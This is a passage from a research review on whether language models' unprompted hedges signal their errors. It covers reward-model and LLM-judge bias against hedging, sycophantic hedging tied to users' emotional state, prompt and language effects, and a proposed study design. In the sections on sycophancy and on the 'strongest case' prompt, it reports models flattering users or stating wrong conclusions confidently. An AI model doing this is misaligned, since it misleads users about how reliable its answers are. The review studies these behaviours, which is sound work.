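|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Questions of opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The student did not grade the answers, but the factual questions were so easy ("Who wrote Hamlet?") that the risk of error was probably close to zero throughout. It therefore can't explain much of the change in hedging. One prompt asked for caveats and another banned them, so the result mostly shows that models follow instructions. The scoring also counted some plain facts as hedging. One answer scored a point for mentioning that the boiling point of water varies with atmospheric pressure.

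*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) came closer to a slant test. A model was given summaries of four made-up studies and asked to report on each under four prompts: a neutral one, and others asking for complete honesty, the strongest case that the findings mattered, or brutal criticism. Another model compared each report's conclusion with the correct one. Each figure below covers 30 reports on one of two studies. In the "confounded" study, response length explained an apparent effect. The "underpowered" study was too small to settle anything.

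| Prompt | Confounded: hedge words | Confounded: wrong | Underpowered: hedge words | Underpowered: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.6 | 0% | 6.8 | 3% |
| Complete honesty | 1.2 | 0% | 1.6 | 13% |
| Strongest case | 2.5 | 0% | 1.6 | 100% |
| Brutal criticism | 5.1 | 0% | 5.4 | 70% |

The confounded study is almost exactly the test described above. All 120 reports reached the right conclusion, but the average number of hedge words ranged from 1.2 to 5.1 depending on the prompt. The underpowered study is more worrying. Asking for the strongest case made every report wrong, usually because it confidently declared that there was no effect, yet those reports had about a quarter as many hedge words as the neutral ones.

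The request for honesty reduced hedging in all four studies, even though it included an instruction to point out what was uncertain. It also included an instruction not to "soften" anything, which may explain the drop. Someone who adds such a request to get more trustworthy answers could get fewer warnings.

These counts are a rough measure because they are totals per report, so longer reports would tend to score higher, and because many of the words may express doubt about the study rather than about the model's reading of it. Balani and Panda write that brutal criticism produced the most hedge words for every study, but in their own figures the neutral prompt produced more for the underpowered study.

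A user's mood can also affect how much a model hedges. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) added descriptions of the user's emotional state to posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. Models then used significantly more hedges per sentence in 35 of 49 comparisons, particularly when the user was sad, lonely or distressed. They also hedged more when they disagreed with the user. Opinions can't be graded, so these extra hedges may be harmless politeness. On factual questions, the same habit would be a problem because models could hedge correct answers when users most need clear ones. For example, if a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model might politely reply that the capital is "probably" Canberra.

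### Roles and identities

The role-playing experiments by Ulmer and colleagues, described earlier, included an employee trying to impress a boss and a suspect facing an interrogator. To measure whether the models used their words appropriately, they calculated Yule's Y from four counts:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

Here a is the number of wrong answers with a hedge, b the number of right answers with a hedge, c the number of wrong answers with a strengthener such as "certainly", and d the number of right answers with a strengthener. A Y of 1 means that all the hedges are on wrong answers and all the strengtheners on right ones, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse of what a reader would expect. If a, b, c and d are 30, 10, 20 and 60, Y is 0.5.

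This measure is useful here because it does not depend on how much a model hedges overall. If a role doubled the hedges on right and wrong answers alike, the counts would be 60, 20, 20 and 60, and Y would still be 0.5. Ulmer and colleagues found that Y varied drastically between roles, which suggests that a role can change how well hedges match errors as well as how often a model hedges. However, some of the extreme values may be due to chance. There were only 250 questions, and a model that used few strengtheners could easily have used none in its wrong answers, which makes Y exactly 1.

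Sadi and colleagues also varied who was asking. They put 50 harmless medical questions to their five models, either with no introduction or with a sentence identifying the user as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Answers averaged 188 words for the anonymous user and between 259 and 268 words for the others. In a similar test with safety questions, 99% of answers to patients included a safety warning, compared with 91% for anonymous users, 94% for physicians and 90% for researchers.

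Neither result shows that identity affects hedging. A warning never to mix bleach and ammonia is a confident statement, and Sadi and colleagues did not count hedges in these answers. The difference in length could also distort a count of hedges. Putting the same introductions before the 142 factual questions, which already have answer keys, would properly test whether identity affects hedging, with little extra work.

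### Language

The clearest evidence that hedging depends on more than the risk of error comes from comparing languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, put 7,494 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included five confident and five uncertain sample answers, so the models' hedges were prompted rather than spontaneous. Speakers of each language rated how certain GPT-4o's expressions sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated the Llama models' expressions.

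GPT-4o's accuracy was similar in all five languages, at 81% in English and 76–78% in the others, but its wording differed. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak ones such as "I think", compared with no more than 4% in English. Strong expressions made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Accuracy in Japanese and Mandarin differed by only about one percentage point, so the risk of error can't explain much of the difference in wording between them.

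The pattern roughly matches what linguists have found in human speech. Japanese speakers often use weak expressions by default, while German and Mandarin speakers use strong ones more often. Some of the difference may also come from the method. The sample phrases and ratings came from different people in each language, and the Mandarin raters agreed with one another only modestly (kappa of 0.26).

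Readers might adjust for these habits. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each language except Mandarin, where the models produced too few weak expressions to test. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening words of the model's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strong expressions 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on weak expressions more in Japanese than in English.

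Discounting hedges and trusting confident statements is risky with GPT-4o, though it is sensible with a person who hedges out of habit. GPT-4o's strong expressions were wrong 15% of the time in Japanese and 11% in English. Multiplying these error rates by how often people relied on such answers gives about a 12% chance of accepting an error in Japanese and 7% in English, so the extra hedges didn't make Japanese readers safer.

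### Hesitancy as a habit of style

Models may also hedge because the kind of text they are writing usually contains hedges. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in several collections of text, including news, books and Reddit comments, and found that the most common expressions differed between collections. Expressions that were common in the collections also tended to be common in models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. The researchers can't be sure that the models had trained on those texts, but the result fits the idea that models learn some hedges from the text they are trained on.

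Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tries to separate such habits from real doubt. He compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model labelled two kinds of marker:

- **Genuine markers** give a degree of confidence or a source for the claim, as in "probably", "might" or "judging by the biopsy results".
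- **Performed markers** sound thoughtful without giving either, as in "deeply nuanced" or "from a certain perspective".

| Markers per 100 sentences | Human experts | Human non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |

Models used performed markers at twice the human rate, while their use of genuine markers fell between the two human groups. The four models did not differ significantly, though the sample included only 12 or 13 essays from some of them. Unlike the human writers, the models were also told to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have encouraged phrases like "deeply nuanced". He did not systematically check the labels against human ones.

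Bakhshi's "genuine" and "performed" categories separate specific expressions of doubt from unspecific ones, but the text alone can't show which expressions reflect real doubt. A model might write "probably" out of habit in every other sentence, and it would still count as genuine. "It depends on how one defines causation" counts as performed, but it may be exactly what a careful philosopher would say. To check for real doubt, researchers would still have to grade the claim or sample the answer again, and neither is easy with an argumentative essay. Many performed markers also aren't hedges in the usual sense, because calling a subject "deeply nuanced" doesn't make any particular claim less certain.

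### Training that discourages hedges

Companies often train chatbots on human preferences. People choose between pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a program that gives higher scores to the answers it predicts people would prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If people tend to choose the more confident answer, the reward model will learn to give hedged answers lower scores, and the chatbot will learn to leave hedges out.

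Ulmer and colleagues describe two early signs that training with reward models affects hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that reward models scored plain statements highest and gave hedged ones negative scores, and that overconfident wording was less common in models without this kind of training. Leng and colleagues later found that reward models also tended to score answers higher when they stated high confidence.

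Newer reward models still penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a public ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

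A little algebra shows why this could break the link between hedges and errors. Suppose a hedge costs c points of reward when an answer is right and earns g points when it is wrong. If the chance of error is q, hedging raises the average reward when q × g is greater than (1 − q) × c, which is the same as:

q > c / (c + g)

If c is 1 and g is 2, the threshold is one third. Training would then encourage a model to hedge the answers it can identify as more than one-third likely to be wrong, and its hedges would track its errors. But in the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, g is negative, because a hedge lowers the score of a wrong answer too. Hedging then loses points however likely an error is, so training pushes the model to drop every hedge, including those that had marked its mistakes. If hedges earned points on right and wrong answers alike, training would push the model to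 hedge everything, which would be just as uninformative.

The bias plausibly passes from reward models to chatbots, but these results don't prove it. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much of the bias passes on, and other parts of training could weaken or reverse it. Reward models also don't always favour directness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they liked vague statements more than people did. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred answers in one set of training examples had more hedges by accident. Training on that set raised the correlation between a reward model's preferences and the difference in hedging from 0.07 to 0.26.

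Some developers penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows more hedges in longer descriptions. Each hedge over the limit cuts the reward by about 10%, so five extra hedges leave about 61% of it. A limit is reasonable because a model could otherwise hedge every detail to avoid being marked wrong. But the penalty is the same whether the hedged detail is right or wrong, and a description of a blurry photograph may need more hedges than the limit allows.

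Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then subtracted the typical difference before the model scored an answer. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. A related correction for answers labelled "low", "medium" or "high" confidence was harder to get right. In one model, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but a 50% stronger correction cut it to 0.01. In another, the standard correction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Developers would therefore need to tune the correction for each reward model and check it against graded answers.

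### Judges that mark hedged answers wrong

Researchers often use language models to grade answers, and these judges can have the same bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) added hedges or strengtheners to answers that people had already graded, without changing the content. The judges were given the reference answer, so the wording should have made no difference.

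When GPT-4o judged correct answers written by GPT-4, it accepted 92.7% of the plain versions but only 73.7% of the hedged ones. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of the plain versions and 47.8% of the hedged ones. GPT-4 Turbo was barely affected, so the bias isn't inevitable. Human graders were about equally accurate with plain and hedged answers (87.3% and 87.0%), although they agreed slightly less often on the hedged ones. People may still prefer confident answers when choosing which one they like rather than checking an answer against a key.

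The bias can also change which model seems better. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, it won only 22.8%. A company that chose its models by such comparisons would select against hedging even if it never trained on the judge's verdicts.

For anyone comparing hedges with error rates, a biased judge can create a result out of nothing. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, hedges 200 of them, and is wrong 30% of the time whether or not it hedges. GPT-4o's figures from this study include the share of wrong answers it correctly rejected, which was 82.1% for plain answers and 88.6% for hedged ones. Applying its figures gives:

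| | Really wrong | Marked wrong by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hedged answers | 60 (30%) | 90 (45%) |
| 800 plain answers | 240 (30%) | 238 (30%) |

The hedges carry no information, but the judge's mistakes create a gap of 15 percentage points. The audit described earlier avoids this problem because its graders never see the hedges.

Newer judges may handle hedges better, but they don't appear to be better at ignoring irrelevant details in general. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of details that should not affect a verdict. The typical 2026 language model changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, slightly above GPT-4o's 8.7. That average doesn't show how current judges treat hedges, so researchers should test their own judge on plain and hedged copies of the same answers.

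### When recalibration can fix the slant

Hedging that is biased by something other than the risk of error can still be useful if the bias is stable. If a model hedges much more in Japanese than in English, researchers can grade a sample of answers in each language and calculate a separate error rate for the hedged ones. Readers can then interpret a hedge using the rate for its language, even if the two rates differ.

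That works only if the hedges still separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong, and hedges 120 of the wrong answers and 70 of the right ones. One prompt change removes 90% of its hedges at random, while another adds hedges to a random half of its unhedged answers. Neither change alters the answers themselves.

| | Error rate, hedged | Error rate, plain | AUROC |
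|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 63% | 22% | 0.65 |
| Most hedges removed | 63% | 29% | 0.52 |
| Hedges added | 35% | 22% | 0.58 |

When most hedges disappear, the remaining ones are as informative as before, but plain answers become almost as risky as the average answer. When hedges are added, the risk of error in plain answers stays the same, but a hedge becomes a much weaker sign of error. Recalibration gives the reader the correct error rates in each row, but it can't restore the original AUROC, because the wording no longer shows which answers the model would have hedged.

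Recalibration also fails when nobody knows which correction to apply. A reader can see which language an answer is in, but may not know that a company's hidden instructions demanded straight answers or that the user had sounded upset. An error rate averaged over all these conditions may be wrong for each of them. A correction can also go out of date when the company retrains the model, so researchers would have to grade new answers after every update.

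If a model's original wording no longer indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong, that information must come from another source. For example, the rewriting method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* could restore useful hedges to a model that had learned to drop them, as long as its wrong answers vary more than its right ones.

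## From single answers to an index of hedging

A bank that follows the economic policy uncertainty index never has to rely on a single newspaper article, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose usually has only one answer. Baker and colleagues validated the index as an average over many articles. The computer misjudged many individual articles, but its index still closely matched the human readers' index because such mistakes partly cancel out. Averaging needs a lot of text, and although ten newspapers were enough for a monthly index, the daily one used an archive covering about 1,500.

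Researchers could average a model's hedges in a similar way:

Hedging index = hedged answers / attempted answers

Researchers can calculate an index of hedging, the share of attempted answers that are hedged, for a subject, a model or a month. If a model attempts 500 legal questions and hedges 60 of its answers, its index for law is 12%. If the index is high in the subjects where the model makes many mistakes, that shows that the model hedges more in its weak subjects, but not that the mistakes are in the hedged answers.

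### Two subjects pooled together

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in each of two subjects. In the easy subject, it gets 10% wrong and hedges 10% of its answers. In the hard subject, it gets 50% wrong and hedges 40%. Within each subject, hedged and unhedged answers are equally likely to be wrong.

| | Easy subject | Hard subject | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 10 of 100 (10%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |
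| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 90 of 900 (10%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 390 of 1,500 (26%) |

Within a subject, these hedges carry no information about which answers are wrong, yet the pooled figures make them look useful, with a gap of 16 percentage points and an AUROC of 0.57, slightly higher than the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found for real hedges. Someone with time to check 500 answers would find 210 errors by checking the hedged ones, but about 250 by checking answers from the hard subject regardless of hedging.

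Covariance, a measure of how far two things vary together, shows where the gap comes from. For hedges and errors, it is the share of answers that are both hedged and wrong, minus the product of the share hedged and the share wrong. It splits into two parts:

Pooled covariance = average covariance within subjects + covariance between subject averages

The pooled covariance is 210/2,000 − (0.25 × 0.30), or 0.03. Within the easy subject it is 10/1,000 − (0.1 × 0.1), or zero, and it is also zero within the hard subject. All of the 0.03 therefore comes from the difference between the subjects. A hedging index uses only the subject averages, so it can't measure covariance within a subject.

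An index can also fail to reflect hedges that work well. Suppose the model hedges 200 answers in each subject. In the easy subject these include all 100 errors, and in the hard one all 200 are wrong. The hedges are very informative, but the index is 20% in both subjects and doesn't show that one is much harder.

Error rates differ enough between real question sets for pooling to matter. On complete questions, the models tested by Sadi and colleagues got 18.4% of the TriviaQA answers wrong, 58.3% of the clinical ones and 64.4% of the school geography ones. The geography figure is misleading because fourteen questions, some of them in geography, asked "Which of the following" without listing any options, and the models answered even the complete versions of these wrong 91.8% of the time. A researcher comparing a hedging index with these error rates would have concluded that geography was the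 models' weakest subject, when many of the questions were missing their answer options.

### Comparing models and months

An index of hedging can mislead someone who uses it to compare models. In the same study, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Next hedged the largest shares of their wrong answers, at 39% and 29%, but had the two lowest error rates on complete questions. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but a better model could plausibly be both more accurate and more likely to express doubt. In that case, someone who chose the model that hedged least would get a worse one.

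A monthly index can also change because people ask different questions. If 20% of the questions in January come from the hard subject above, the hedging index is 16% and the error rate is 18%. If that share rises to 80% by June, the index reaches 34% and the error rate 42%. Both rise even though the model has not changed. Asking the same questions every month would prevent this, as long as the developers don't add those questions to the training data.

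### Where an index is still useful

A hedging index could help most in subjects where answers can't be graded cheaply. Suppose a company has graded a chatbot's answers in forty subjects and found that error rates rise fairly steadily with the hedging index. It then finds an index of 35% for questions about local planning rules, for which it has no answer key. The company can't tell from the index which of those answers are wrong, but it has a good reason to hire a planning expert to grade some of them before hiring experts in subjects with an index of 5%.

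The number of subjects limits how much we can learn from such a relationship, however many answers each subject contains. A correlation of 0.7 across ten subjects has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.92. With forty subjects, the interval narrows to about 0.50 to 0.83.

A high index is stronger evidence of a high error rate than a low index is of a low one, because a subject full of popular misconceptions could have a low index and a high error rate. Habits of wording can also make the index misleading. For example, a reader relying on it would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o knew much less in Japanese than in Mandarin.

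### Uncertainty measured from forecast errors

Some economists measure uncertainty from errors instead of words or market prices. Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2015), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, define it as the typical size of the surprise that remains after someone has made the best possible forecast:

Uncertainty = √(expected value of (outcome − best forecast)²)

If ice cream sales double every July, they vary a lot but are not very uncertain, because everyone can predict the increase. To apply this idea to the US economy, Jurado and colleagues forecast 132 monthly series, such as industrial production and housing starts, using patterns from 279 economic and financial indicators. They then estimated how the size of the forecast errors changed over time and averaged these estimates across the series.

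The measure built by Jurado and colleagues shows far fewer periods of high uncertainty than the popular alternatives. An earlier study listed 17 spikes in stock market volatility, but the new measure was unusually high in only three episodes from July 1960 to December 2011, all around deep recessions. It barely rose in October 1987, when share prices crashed and the VXO, an older relative of the VIX, jumped. Its correlation with the VXO is about 0.5. Jurado and colleagues conclude that much of the variation in popular measures does not come from uncertainty.

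Removing what is already predictable would be equally useful in a study of hedges. Anyone who knows that a question comes from the hard subject above can predict that the answer is often wrong, so the study should measure only what hedges add to that prediction. The comparison is limited because the economists' errors come from a statistical model whose forecasts carried no expressions of doubt.

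Rossi and Sekhposyan (2015), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Indices Based on Nowcast and Forecast Error Distributions*, use the errors of professional forecasters instead. Their indexes measure how unexpected an outcome is by comparing its forecast error with the usual spread of those errors. For example, growth is very unexpected if it misses the forecast by more than it has in 95% of other quarters. The indexes don't measure whether the forecasters had warned that their forecasts might be wrong.

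The closest parallel to testing a model's hedges is a survey that records each person's forecast, stated uncertainty and eventual error. Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2022) analyse such a survey of about 1,750 US firms. Managers give several possible growth rates for their own firm and assign a probability to each. When managers were more uncertain, their forecast errors tended to be larger.

This is encouraging evidence that people's stated doubts can track their errors. But the managers gave numbers because the survey asked for them, so they were not hedging spontaneously. Pooling the managers could also produce this relationship even if none of them could tell a risky year from a safe one, because managers in volatile industries probably express more doubt and make bigger errors every year. A stricter test is whether managers make bigger errors than usual after expressing more doubt than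 usual.

*Forecasting Using Text-Based Uncertainty Measures* (Benson, Hull and colleagues, 2023) tested whether uncertain language in newspapers predicted later changes in consumer prices. The study used a small language model to find words expressing uncertainty in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, and calculated the share of such words in articles about inflation. When the *Journal*'s average for the past year was high compared with the past four years, prices tended to change more over the next year. The *Times* scores did not predict this, and neither did shorter-term changes in either newspaper's scores. The two newspapers' inflation scores had a correlation of only 0.14, so it is unlikely that both were good measures of the same uncertainty.

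The test also counts any large change in prices as a success, even one that everybody expected, which is not uncertainty by the standard of Jurado and colleagues. A better test would count uncertainty words in a central bank's own reports and compare them with the errors in the forecasts printed in those reports. Each hedge would then appear with the claim it qualifies, as it does in a chatbot's answer.

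### A design for a full study

No published study appears to have combined the economists' tests with graded answers to find out whether a model's unelicited hedges work. The following design is a proposal that draws on the studies described so far:

1. Write new questions in at least twenty subjects and have experts remove any that are broken or ambiguous. Set aside a quarter of the subjects until the end.
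2. Ask each question 20 times using an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention uncertainty.
3. Split the answers into claims, and have one team grade the claims with the hedges removed.
4. Have a separate labeller find the hedges, and check it with the human audit described earlier.
5. Compare hedging on right and wrong claims within each subject, and then within each question.
6. Repeat the comparison in the subjects set aside, without changing the definition of a hedge or any other rule.

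The questions have to be new because models may have seen the answers to old ones. In *Large Language Models*, an econometric guide to using these models in research, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) found signs that the models had been trained on common economic datasets. A model that has memorised the answers will make few errors and may rarely hedge.

Someone choosing which legal answers to check needs the comparison within subjects from the fifth step. The comparison within questions is a narrower test of whether the model hedges more on its wrong attempts at a question than on its right ones. Researchers can average the differences between wrong and right answers to the same question, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues did. If a model answers a question correctly 12 times and hedges 3 of those answers, then gets it wrong 8 times and hedges 4, the difference in hedging rates is 50%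 − 25%, or 25 percentage points.

Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty more completely than the regression used by Sadi and colleagues. They gave each question its own baseline, but that kind of regression pulls the baselines towards the average, so some of the difference between easy and hard questions can remain in the result. However, comparing answers to the same question leaves out every mistake the language model makes consistently, and readers most need warning about those mistakes. The study therefore has to report both comparisons.

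Repeated answers and similar questions also contain less information than their number suggests. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) tested models on 889 exam items built from only 25 templates, and calculated its margins of error by template instead of by item. It also declined to run a pooled significance test on four series of models, because they had all answered the same items. A rough formula shows how much this can matter:

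Effective sample size = answers / (1 + (answers per group − 1) × correlation within groups)

With about 36 items per template and a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same template, 889 items provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. Researchers studying hedges should likewise use clustered standard errors, which account for similarity among answers to the same question or family of questions.

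Holding out whole subjects is a stricter test than holding out random questions, because a rule can work well in familiar subjects and fail in new ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested several warning signs that take little compute, including the hedge-to-verify ratio from *SELFDOUBT*, on a model that runs on Apple devices. None worked reliably on both trivia and school mathematics. Response length worked best on the mathematics, whereas *SELFDOUBT* found the ratio better than length for larger models. The Apple model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and was close to useless on both tasks, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.52.

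### When errors are rare

Checking hedges against error rates requires wrong answers, and good models give few on ordinary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, so one run through the exam would produce only about 11 to 22 wrong answers from each of them.

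To plan a study, suppose that a model hedges 24.7% of its wrong answers and 11.1% of its right ones, the rates that Sadi and colleagues found. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level:

Answers needed = 7.84 × [w(1 − w)/e + r(1 − r)/(1 − e)] / (w − r)²

Here w is the hedged share of wrong answers, r is the hedged share of right answers and e is the error rate.

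| Error rate | Answers needed | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (as in *Wrong with Confidence*) | 250 | 110 |
| 10% | 830 | 83 |
| 4% | 2,000 | 80 |
| 2% | 4,000 | 80 |

When errors are fairly rare, a study making one overall comparison for one model needs about 80 errors, whatever the error rate. At a 2% error rate, that takes about 4,000 answers, and testing twenty subjects separately would take about 80,000. Labelling mistakes increase the number needed. With a labeller that finds 45% of hedges and wrongly flags 5% of plain answers, as in the earlier 1,000-answer example, the single comparison would take about 17,000 answers instead of 4,000.

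The requirement may be higher still, because errors are probably rarer on easy everyday questions than on the prompts Kelly and colleagues used. They looked for prompts that models get wrong, keeping an initial prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. In addition, 73% of the exam's wrong answers involved visual perception. If models also hedge more when they describe images, pooling images with text would create the same problem as pooling easy and hard subjects.

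The exam would also be too small for comparing closely related questions. Its prompts come in 136 families of four. The top five models could solve every family at least some of the time, and on average they were consistently right on 85.8% of them, which leaves only about 19 families per model with both right and wrong answers to compare.

Researchers can read far fewer answers if software can grade them. If the software grades 5,000 answers and 2% are wrong, researchers could look for hedges in all 100 wrong answers and a random 200 of the 4,900 right ones. Reading these 300 gives about the same chance of detecting a difference in hedging between wrong and right answers as reading 4,000 answers chosen at random.

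They would then have to weight the results. Suppose the readers find 25 hedges among the wrong answers and 22 among the right ones. In the sample, 25 of 47 hedged answers are wrong, or 53%. But each right answer in the sample represents 24.5 in the full set, so the 22 represent 539, and the true error rate of hedged answers is 25 in 564, or 4.4%. For unhedged answers it is 1.7%. Hedged answers are more than twice as likely to be wrong, but over 95% of them are right. Someone who checked all the hedged answers would read about 23 for each error found, compared with 50 when checking answers at random.

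### Correcting the labels

When a language model labels the hedges, the choice of model and prompt can change the result. Ludwig and colleagues had five GPT models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts for each model. They then estimated how the labels related to later share prices, and the estimates differed in size and sometimes in direction depending on the model and prompt. Someone studying hedges could easily try several labellers and, without meaning to mislead, keep the one that made the hedges look most informative.

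Ludwig and colleagues' solution is the kind of correction described earlier, which estimates the labeller's bias from a small human-labelled sample and subtracts it. In tests on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, they corrected labels for 5,000 bills using 250 human labels. This removed nearly all the bias and gave more precise results than the human labels alone. Even 125 labels worked well.

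Those numbers would not be enough for hedges when errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, a random sample of 250 answers would include only about five wrong ones. Even with a fairly good labeller, which finds 82% of hedges and wrongly flags 5% of plain answers, the estimated bias would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Choosing 125 wrong and 125 right answers instead would reduce the margin to about 7 points. That is still large compared with the difference of about 14 points assumed above, so an important study should label several hundred of each.

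### Results that would count against the hedges

Before collecting any answers, researchers should decide how small a difference in hedging rates between wrong and right answers would make the hedges useless. Suppose they set the threshold at 5 percentage points, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.525. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference within subjects runs from −2 to 4 points, the hedges have failed, even if the pooled difference is large. If the interval runs from −10 to 20 points, the study was too small to show whether the hedges are useful.

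Hedges would also fail as a general warning if the difference disappeared in the subjects set aside, or if hedges did not improve a prediction based on subject and answer length. A difference clear within subjects but absent within questions would be a milder failure, since hedges would still mark hard questions. The slant test could count against hedges if changing the user's mood or job shifted hedging as much as being wrong did.

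The hedging index needs its own test. Researchers could use the index and the graded subjects to predict error rates in the subjects set aside, then compare those predictions with guessing the average error rate every time. If the index did no better than that guess, it would not help find weak subjects. The index could also pass this test even if hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain answers in the same subject, as in the example of the easy and hard subjects. A company could then use the index to decide which subjects to grade first, but it should not tell users that a plain answer is safer than a hedged one in the same subject.
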